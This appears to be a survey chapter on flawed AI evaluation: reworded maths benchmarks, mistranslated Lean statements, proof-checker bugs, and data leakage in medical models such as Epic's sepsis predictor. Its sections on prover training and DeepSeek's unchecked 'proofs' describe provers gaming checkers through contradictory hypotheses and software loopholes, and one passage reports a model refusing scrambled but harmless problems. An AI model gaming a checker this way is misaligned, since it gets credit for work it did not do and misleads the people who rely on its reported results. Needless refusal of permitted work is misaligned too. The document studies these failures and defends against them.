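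|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

This measure ignores wrong answers that became right, so it can be high even if average accuracy stays the same. If a model has an independent 75% chance of solving each version of a problem, it will get the first right and the second wrong 19% of the time. The results for new names may therefore reflect general unreliability more than any effect of the names. General unreliability can't fully explain the results for number formats, because Mistral's 63.1% means that it solved at least 63.1% of the original problems and at most 36.9% of the reformatted ones. Some of that drop could come from scoring, if the model copied the new format into its answer and the scoring program did not recognise it.

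*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. Some had no numbers, while others came from different GsM8K problems and usually contained numbers. In the last column, there are two added sentences for every original one.

| Model | Original | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence with numbers | Many sentences with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
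| OpenAI o3 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.2% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost as well as the large commercial models on the original problems, but much worse once irrelevant numbers appeared.

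In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder problems, from the American competition AIME. They left the mathematics unchanged but rearranged the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and told the models how to undo every change except the simplest. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the strongest models, lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer, which the average alone does not show. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack.

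### The natural number game with meaningless names

A model can also do well in formal mathematics by recognising familiar names. The Natural Number Game teaches people to prove the basic facts of arithmetic from a few axioms. It uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, so a lucky guess is not enough to pass. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) replaced the names of the game's definitions and theorems with increasingly random strings, so that a model could no longer tell from a name like "add" that an operation was addition.

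Five models attempted the game's 68 problems five times at each of six levels of scrambling, from the original names to completely random ones. Li tested whether each model's success rate varied between levels. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if scrambling had no effect.

| Model | Type | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 |
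| GPT-4o | General | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised in proofs | 0.308 |

The two general models did significantly worse with scrambled names. Li concludes that the other three kept the same accuracy, but a p-value above 0.05 does not show that, and GPT-5's p-value was only just above 0.05. All five models took significantly longer. This could mean that the logic was harder for them to follow, although random strings also take longer to read and write than ordinary words.

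Renaming leaves the structure of arithmetic unchanged, so a strong model might still recognise it. Li found no model that translated the strings back into their usual meanings or mentioned the standard theory, but a model could use the resemblance to ordinary arithmetic without mentioning it.

### Does a drop prove memorisation?

Memorisation of the original problems is only one of several possible causes when a model's score drops after the problems are reworded. Researchers often argue that it must be the cause, because a model that truly reasoned would not be affected by a change of wording. Sun and colleagues suggest memorisation as the explanation for their results.

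One possible explanation for the difference between a model's scores on original and altered problems is chance. *GSM-Symbolic* compared each model's scores on 50 altered sets with its score on the 100 original questions, using a test that treats the original score as exact. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions could easily fall between 84% and 96%. Ivanova and colleagues argued that the comparison should allow for uncertainty in both scores, and ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues for using such statistics in language model evaluations generally. The researchers at Apple replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the experiment and tests, separately for each model, whether the difference between original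 and altered problems is significant.

The altered problems may also be harder. Larger numbers, for example, can make arithmetic mistakes more likely whether or not a model has seen the original problem, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* also tests whether larger numbers explain the drop on *GSM-Symbolic*. Rearranged text is harder too, because language models process text in chunks of several characters and may struggle to recover single letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 AIME problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so most of that gap must come from decoding the text. Additional text alone can also lower accuracy. When Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in a row, every open-weight model they tested did worse on the last one.

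A third possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that some of the problems were ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the added-clause test on leading models from 2026. The drop became much smaller once the author removed problems where the added clause might really change the calculation. The models had apparently assumed that the extra information was relevant, which was reasonable and what a student in an exam might do.

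Other evidence for memorisation has similar weaknesses. Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from GSM8K problems, and models still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time. This is a partial-input test, like removing the X-ray from a medical question. But a model could sometimes guess the missing question without having seen the problem before. If a story gives a house's purchase price, repair costs and rise in value, the profit is an obvious thing to calculate.

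A better test is to check which wrong answer the model gives. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that memorisation and reasoning lead to opposite predictions. If a small edit changes the correct answer, a model that has memorised the problem should still give the old answer, while one that reasons should give the new one. If the edit changes only the wording, a model that reasons should be unaffected, but one that has memorised the problem may fail. An overall drop in accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but a tendency to repeat the old answer would be strong evidence of memorisation.

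Some results fit poorly with memorisation as the main cause. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, with an arithmetic mistake such as 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and larger ones much less. A model that recalled the final answer would not have needed the faulty step, so the small models seem to have calculated from it without checking it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that when rewording a problem changed a model's answer, the problem also tended to be hard for other models. This suggests that the changes partly reflect difficulty, though models trained on similar text may also have memorised the same problems.

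Memorisation still occurs. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* cites tests on new problems, written to avoid overlap with training data, in which part of the drop was attributed to memorisation. How much has to be measured for each model.

A model may also keep a steady score on altered problems without reasoning through them. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that some models became more robust to altered problems when researchers trained them to write out their intermediate results less often. The researchers tested whether these models were reasoning around the alterations or silently correcting them, but neither explanation fitted the results. The models seem to have relied on pattern recognition by default, and so made less use of the steps that the researchers had changed.

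## Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement and faults in the checker

A model can reach the right answer to a word problem through faulty reasoning, and a grader who sees only the answer won't notice. Lean avoids this problem by checking every step of a proof. But a valid proof may still prove a different statement from the one the problem's author intended. Much more rarely, the checking software has a fault.

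### From a problem to a score

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, follow a problem through five stages:

1. Someone picks a problem written in ordinary language, such as a textbook exercise.
2. A person or a language model translates it into a statement that Lean can read. This step is called formalisation.
3. The prover, which is the system under test, receives the Lean statement and writes a proof.
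4. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the proof.
5. The evaluation software counts the accepted proofs and reports a percentage.

Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, the part that checks proofs against a fixed set of logical rules. Provers usually write tactics, which are commands that search for the next steps and assemble a detailed proof. A tactic can contain mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel checks the proof it produces. If the kernel accepts the proof, it establishes the formal statement. The kernel has no access to the original problem, so it cannot check whether the formal statement translates that problem correctly.

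Sometimes the original problem is wrong before it is translated into Lean. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from the company DeepSeek, includes one that gives the whole-number solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ as $x+u\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$, where $u=y-2x$. The pair $x=1$, $y=4$ solves the equation and gives $u=2$, but $1+2\sqrt3$ is not a power of $2+\sqrt3$. The correct formula swaps $x$ and $u$. The Lean version also omits the condition that $u=y-2x$, which is a second mistake.

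### When 2 − 3 equals 0

In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another must give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Similarly, it defines 2/0 and the real square root of −1 as 0. These conventions are consistent and harmless to anyone who knows them, but they cause trouble when a translator writes a minus sign and means ordinary subtraction.

A problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean statements, shows what can happen. It defines $M$ as the set of numbers $a^2+1$ and $N$ as the set of numbers $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that $N$ contains everything in $M$ and more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout:

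| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b^2-4b+5$, ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| $b^2-4b+5$, natural numbers in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The set $M$ is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. In ordinary arithmetic, $N$ is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so the claim is true. In Lean, $N$ lacks both 1 and 2. Since 2 is in $M$, the claim is false, and every prover will fail on this problem, however good it is.

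The same convention can make a false claim provable. "The difference of any two natural numbers is at least 0" fails for 2 − 3 in ordinary arithmetic, but it is trivially true in Lean. Declaring the variables as integers would fix both examples.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

CombiBench, a set of 100 problems about counting and arrangement, once included a faulty translation of an Olympiad problem about an endless word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period $N$. For example, "…ababab…" has minimal period 2. To express "minimal", the translator wrote that the word does not repeat with period $N'$ for any $N'$ smaller than $N$.

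One of those smaller numbers is 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so every word repeats with period 0, and no word can meet the condition. A proof then needs only a few steps:

1. Assume that the word meets all the hypotheses.
2. Apply the minimality condition to 0, which gives that the word does not repeat with period 0.
3. Observe that it does.
4. Conclude whatever the problem asks for, since anything follows from a contradiction.

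The last step is standard logic. "If P, then Q" applies only to cases where P holds, and here there are none. Under the same assumptions, the same proof would work if the problem asked for a million special words or for a proof that 0 = 1. The kernel is right to accept the proof, but finding it is no evidence that a prover can solve the Olympiad problem. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

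Zero causes a similar problem in FormalMath. One exercise assumes that, for every positive $n$, the terms $a_d$ of a sequence, taken over the divisors $d$ of $n$, add up to $2^n$. The Lean version omits the condition that $n$ is positive. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for $n=0$ the sum is 0 while $2^0$ is 1, and the hypothesis implies that 0 = 1.

Leaving something out of a formal statement can make it easier or harder to prove. In a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality and then find when the two sides are equal. Several Lean versions keep only the inequality, which is less work. Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem harder to prove, because it has to hold in more cases. An early CombiBench statement was that any 997 points have at least 1,991 different midpoints, with no requirement that the points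 be distinct. This is false if all 997 points are in the same place, because they then have only one midpoint.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe both kinds of omission as weakening the statement, but only a missing conclusion does so. One of their examples is also doubtful. They say that a textbook theorem about linear maps requires a finite-dimensional vector space, and that the Lean version wrongly omits this condition. The theorem holds in every dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses freely, so the Lean statement is true, though more general than the exercise.

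### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that inspect Lean statements for such faults on a large scale. One looks for subtraction on natural numbers, tries to prove from the problem's hypotheses that the result can't fall below zero, and reports a warning if the proof fails. Others look for possible division by zero, search for numbers that refute the theorem, or try to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other.

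They ran these programs on 13 published versions of five benchmarks: FormalMath, ProverBench, CombiBench, miniF2F (488 competition-style problems) and ProofNet (371 undergraduate exercises). The programs reported 4,833 findings and produced a machine-checkable certificate for 398 of them. The table gives a selection.

| Version | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
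| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Lean 4 version of 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later update of that version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The number of findings is a poor guide to the number of errors. The miniF2F update, for example, has more findings than the 2023 version but fewer certified faults. Many findings are false alarms because the hypotheses rule out the dangerous case in a way the program did not detect. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed about a third of them and kept every confirmed fault.

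ProverBench's 199 findings about axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, probably make up nearly half of the 398 certified faults. If a problem file declares a claim as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the claim by citing it. This fault is serious, but it comes from how one benchmark's files were written, and the same edit would probably fix most cases. The other 12 versions have 190 certified faults among 9,993 problems, or 1.9%, with many problems counted more than once because the versions overlap.

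These programs can't compare a Lean statement with the English original, so they miss any mistranslation that still produces a sensible theorem. The true number of faults could therefore be much higher than the certified number, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not estimate it.

### How faulty statements change the score

The researchers picked 20 problems that their programs had shown to be unprovable and corrected them by hand. Two provers attempted both versions. Both scored 0 out of 20 on the originals, as any prover would. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Including unprovable problems in a test therefore lowers provers' scores.

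For these provers, the loss over a whole benchmark is probably small. If all 141 certified faults in the full FormalMath made problems unprovable, and a prover could solve 15% of those problems once corrected, its score would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. A stronger prover would lose more because it could solve more of the corrected problems.

Weakened statements raise provers' scores. ProofNet# is a hand-corrected version of ProofNet, and the provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested succeeded less often once the weakened statements were repaired.

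The two effects can hide each other. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 problems are unprovable and another 10 have contradictory hypotheses that every prover exploits. A prover that can solve 60% of sound problems will score 48 + 0 + 10 = 58%, which is close to the correct 60% even though a fifth of the benchmark is faulty. A prover that can solve 30% will score 24 + 0 + 10 = 34%, so the faults reduce the gap between the two provers from 30 points to 24.

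Several versions of the miniF2F benchmark are in wide use, some with corrections that others lack, and papers often don't specify the version. A higher score in a newer paper may therefore partly reflect corrected problem statements.

### An easier version of Erdős Problem 124

Formalisation also matters in research, where there is no answer key. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated the problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

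In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of Problem 124 on its own. The problem starts from a few whole numbers, all at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. The list has to satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i-1}\ \ge\ 1,$$

and this one does, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The available building blocks are the powers 1, 3, 9, …, then 1, 4, 16, …, and 1, 7, 49, …, each usable once. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of such blocks. For example, 12 = 7 + 4 + 1.

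The proof is short. Let $x$ be any block larger than 1. For each $d$ in the list, the powers of $d$ smaller than $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. By the condition above, these sums total at least $x-1$. So if the smaller blocks can make every number up to their total, including $x$ extends the range without leaving a gap. Every positive whole number is therefore a sum of blocks.

The argument depends on having the 1s. A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question, in which the early powers, including the 1s, are not available. The numbers 1 and 2 then cannot be made, and the question is whether every large enough number still can. The harder version also requires that the starting numbers have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it.

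Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a mistranslation that Aristotle exploited. Bloom gave a different account in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Erdős himself had asked the easier question in two problem collections from 1997, and Aristotle's proof of it is correct. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. If so, the mistake was already in Erdős's text, and the Lean statement is an accurate translation of it.

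The result was still less than a reader might infer from "an Erdős problem open for 30 years". Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easier version and compared it in difficulty to a competition problem. Before Bloom commented, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had urged that someone who knew the problem confirm the statement. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a public collection of open problems in Lean, now lists the two versions as separate theorems.

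Aristotle soon produced a better result, a Lean proof of Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof and calls the problem the first Erdős problem that an AI system fully resolved on its own. Provers also help people find faulty statements, because a suspiciously short proof is a reason to reread the statement. In the Erdős collection, people working with Aristotle found missing hypotheses in Problem 56 and a condition placed on the wrong variable in Problem 480.

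### Proofs that never reached the kernel

The kernel worked correctly in all these cases. In April 2025, Wang Jingting, a member of the Lean forum, noticed a different problem with proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper. The prover had used a search command that, in the version of Lean DeepSeek was running, could fail and still report success. When this happened, Lean dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel and displayed no error.

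Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such "proofs", one on miniF2F and two on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The two Putnam theorems are true, so the results did not look odd, but the prover got credit for work it had not done. Niels Voss says in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) that a routine check would have caught these "proofs". Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and that list would have shown that the proof was missing.

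The fault was in the software around the kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it. But the prover was running a July 2024 version of Lean, which was about nine months old by then. Researchers often keep to one version so that their results stay comparable, and doing so also keeps that version's bugs.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Faults in the kernel are more serious. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating this procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

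On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with the help of AI. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because it failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a small proof of "False", from which every other statement follows, and reported it. The developers say they had a fix ready within an hour, in an account that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) announced the corrected release the same day.

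The proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug instead of the kernel's. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the kernel bug was reported, but Kumar's proof had passed an older copy. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

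Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for the August release, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), list twelve changes that fix or strengthen the kernel and related parts. Five of them, including the two July fixes, repair confirmed soundness bugs, which let Lean accept a false theorem. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a fault outside the kernel that made a nonsensical proof look checked. The Trail of Bits researchers had also been working with GPT-5.6.

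Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

An ordinary proof that the kernel has accepted should still be treated as correct. The Collatz disproof needed special code to send a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal front end, which checks the part that the kernel missed and would have rejected the definition. A mathematician or AI system that writes a proof in the usual way will not trigger this fault by accident.

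### Training rewards whatever the checker accepts

Developers also use proof checkers to train provers. In reinforcement learning, the prover attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a proof that the checker accepts and 0 for anything else, so a trick that gets past the checker earns the same reward as a valid proof.

Suppose the prover uses a loophole in a share $e$ of its attempts. The checker accepts a genuine attempt with probability $p$ and a loophole attempt with probability $q$. The average reward is

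$$(1-e)\,p+e\,q = p+e\,(q-p),$$

which rises with $e$ whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. On an easy problem, where $p$ might be 0.95, an unreliable trick that works half the time isn't worth using. On a hard problem with $p=0.02$, the same trick earns 25 times as much as honest work. The pull towards loopholes is therefore strongest on the hardest problems, where a success also attracts the most attention.

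A faulty statement has the same effect. If the training problems include contradictory hypotheses, the prover is rewarded for finding the contradiction and may learn to look for one before attempting the intended proof. As with the shortcuts in image data, the problem is what training rewards.

The evidence does not support the stronger claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Training can only reinforce what a prover has already tried, and a prover might never stumble on an obscure kernel bug. DeepSeek's prover had used a common search command, which it could have learned from human-written code, and three proofs do not show whether training had strengthened the habit. Rute wrote in December 2025 that exploits had so far been rare. That is less reassuring after the discoveries of summer 2026, which showed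 that strong models can now find kernel bugs when people ask them to look.

A strict check at the end of training can remove false successes from the reported score, but the prover has already learned from them. Strict checks should therefore be used during training as well. After the DeepSeek case, Rute (2025) called for a standard checker that has no known exploits and avoids accepting bad proofs, even if that means rejecting a few good ones.

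### Comparator and independent checkers

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the system. The ordinary kernel check is meant for honest attempts. Proofs from a prover trained to pass a checker need the stricter checks used for malicious attempts, even though the prover has no intention to deceive in the human sense.

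The main tool for this is comparator, which Lean's developers were already building when *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) discussed it in October 2025. Someone trusted writes a challenge file that states the theorem without its proof, and the prover submits a solution file. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Lean's example configuration permits three axioms, all standard in ordinary mathematics. The user can also turn on a second checker, nanoda.

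This stops a prover from changing the theorem or adding an extra axiom unnoticed. It also blocks a shortcut in which Lean accepts the result of a compiled program without checking it in the kernel. With that shortcut, a bug anywhere in the compiler could let a false theorem through. Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used it. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

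Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the DeepSeek bug among the faults that comparator does not address. However, comparator seems likely to catch this bug, because it looks for the theorem by name and Lean had dropped the theorem.

Comparator relies on a kernel, and it could accept a proof that exploited the Collatz bug. Of the five soundness bugs in the August release notes, two affected people who used comparator without a second checker. An independent checker helps because a false proof must then pass both programs. The Collatz proof did pass both, but only because of two unrelated bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda, so users need to keep both programs current.

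The second checker also has to be designed independently of the first. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the official design. Lean's developers now publicly test many checkers on proofs known to be bad. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, one of these test pages, lists results for at least a dozen programs and describes another kernel bug, since fixed.

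Quick repairs to the kernel protect only people who install them. After a repair, anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. A developer who rechecks every accepted proof in a benchmark can remove the invalid ones from the score without repeating the proof search.

### Agreeing on the statement

Even two perfect checkers would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Comparator assumes that the challenge file states the intended theorem, so someone has to check that it does.

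For well-known problems, mathematicians can agree on a Lean statement before anyone tries to prove it. Epoch AI runs a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. Each has a fixed Lean statement that a system must prove or disprove. Because the statement is fixed, nobody can adjust the question to fit the answer, and many people can examine it over time. But if it contains a mistake, every system will attempt the same wrong problem.

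Such agreement is much harder to arrange for a minor result in a new paper, as Timothy Chow pointed out in Rute's thread. A referee has to compare the Lean statement with the English one, often without knowing much Lean. The Lean statement may be only a few lines long, but it depends on definitions that depend on other definitions. If a paper defines "periodic" in a way that includes period 0, the theorem can look right but have no real content.

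One way to test a definition is to prove simple facts about it. For example, a sound definition of minimal period should allow a proof in Lean that "…ababab…" has minimal period 2. The faulty CombiBench condition would fail this test because no word satisfies it. A few examples can miss subtler mistakes, so choosing them takes mathematical judgement.

Language models can help people decide which statements to read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pairs of English and Lean statements from a set of 92 problems and asked it to check them for six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It was better at detecting a missing condition than at judging whether a complicated translation preserved the meaning.

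Some users write the formal statement themselves. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reposts an account of work on Erdős Problem 367, in which Gemini Deepthink supplied a proof and Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise it in Lean. The formalisation took two to three hours. Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

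## Detecting failures by changing the test data

A tester can change the data given to a medical system and see what happens to its answers, even though no program can verify those answers step by step the way Lean's kernel verifies a proof. This method needs only the system's outputs, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product whose developer keeps the model secret.

### Keeping related examples together

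Suppose a collection has five X-rays of each patient, and the developer puts a random fifth of all the X-rays in the test set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are all in the test set too is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Almost every test patient therefore also appears in the training set, and if the network can recognise people by their ribs or pacemakers, it can repeat the label it learned for them. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

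The right group depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Claim | Split | Explanation it rules out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on new patients | All of a patient's data on one side | The system recognises individuals | Many patients share the signal, such as a scanner's texture |
| Works at new hospitals | All of a hospital's data on one side | The system recognises the training hospitals | The signal has the same link to the label at every hospital |
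| Works on future patients | Train on earlier data, test on later data | The system uses information from the future | The misleading link has not changed over time |

Another grouped split, used in tests of skill grading, holds out all the data from some surgeons. Splits can also be combined. For example, a split by date usually needs grouping by patient as well, because some patients return after the cut-off.

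Many researchers have not taken these precautions. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), the journal version of the survey mentioned earlier, counts 294 affected papers, down from 329 in the draft. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan had extended their list to 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews by specialists. Eleven reviews found related examples in both the training and test data, four found models that used data from the future, and fourteen found papers with no separate test set.

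These totals do not show how common leakage is, because the reviews covered different kinds of papers and some searched only for flawed ones. One review of machine learning in law accounts for 156 of the 648. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, by the same researchers as the survey, calls the total a vast underestimate because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample.

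Leakage can change a study's conclusion as well as its score. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses from four papers in which complex models had beaten logistic regression, a much older method, at predicting civil wars. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models were no longer substantively better. They needed the code and data to find the errors, because reading the papers would not have revealed them.

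A grouped split does not help if the developer has already used the whole collection for an earlier step, such as choosing which measurements to give the model. It can also put every example of a rare kind of case on the same side. Kostiuchik, Sharan and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical phase and instrument recognition*, found this in Cholec80, a set of 80 videos of gallbladder removal. Researchers often train on 40 of the operations and test on the other 40, which keeps near-identical frames together. But all nine operations that skip the usual first phase are in the training half, so the test score does not measure performance on such operations. Kostiuchik and colleagues suggest moving four of them to the test half.

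### The Epic sepsis model at a new hospital

External validation is stricter than holding out one of the developer's own hospitals because the new site has its own patients, staff and records. It can show that a good score doesn't depend on something peculiar to the original sites.

The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that regularly updates a sepsis risk score for each patient. Epic had developed it with data from three health care organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

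*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

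The drop does not by itself show that the model had learned a shortcut. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a newer Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A tester should therefore also try the developer's definition before blaming the model for a lower score.

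A single new hospital may also be unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the original model from three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network.

### When the new hospital has the same confounder

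A useless model can also score well in external validation. For example, a rule that predicts sepsis whenever a doctor has ordered antibiotics can never warn a doctor who does not already suspect an infection. But if doctors order antibiotics for 80% of patients who turn out to have sepsis and 10% of the others, the rule has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.85. It will have the same figures at every hospital where doctors order antibiotics at these rates, so testing it at more of them would not reveal this flaw.

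Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this problem in the original Epic model. In 85% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues therefore scored the model on 77,582 hospital stays in three ways:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
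|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three rows come from the same external hospital. A tester who calculated only the first row would have concluded that the model worked better than Epic had reported. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, which is about what random alerts would achieve, because 4.9% of the patients had sepsis.

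Reliance on doctors' orders may not explain the whole drop. Earlier predictions are harder, and the model had less information. The scoring method may also have contributed. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score within the period they counted, which was often shorter for patients with sepsis and so gave them fewer chances of a high score. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a member of the team who suspects that the data encode doctors' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. It also reports Epic's reply that other organisations, using different workflows, had published evidence that the model helped patients.

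Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version therefore seems much less dependent on doctors' orders. However, all four systems had retrained the model on their own past patients, so the study tested it on later patients from the same systems, which is not external validation in the strict sense.

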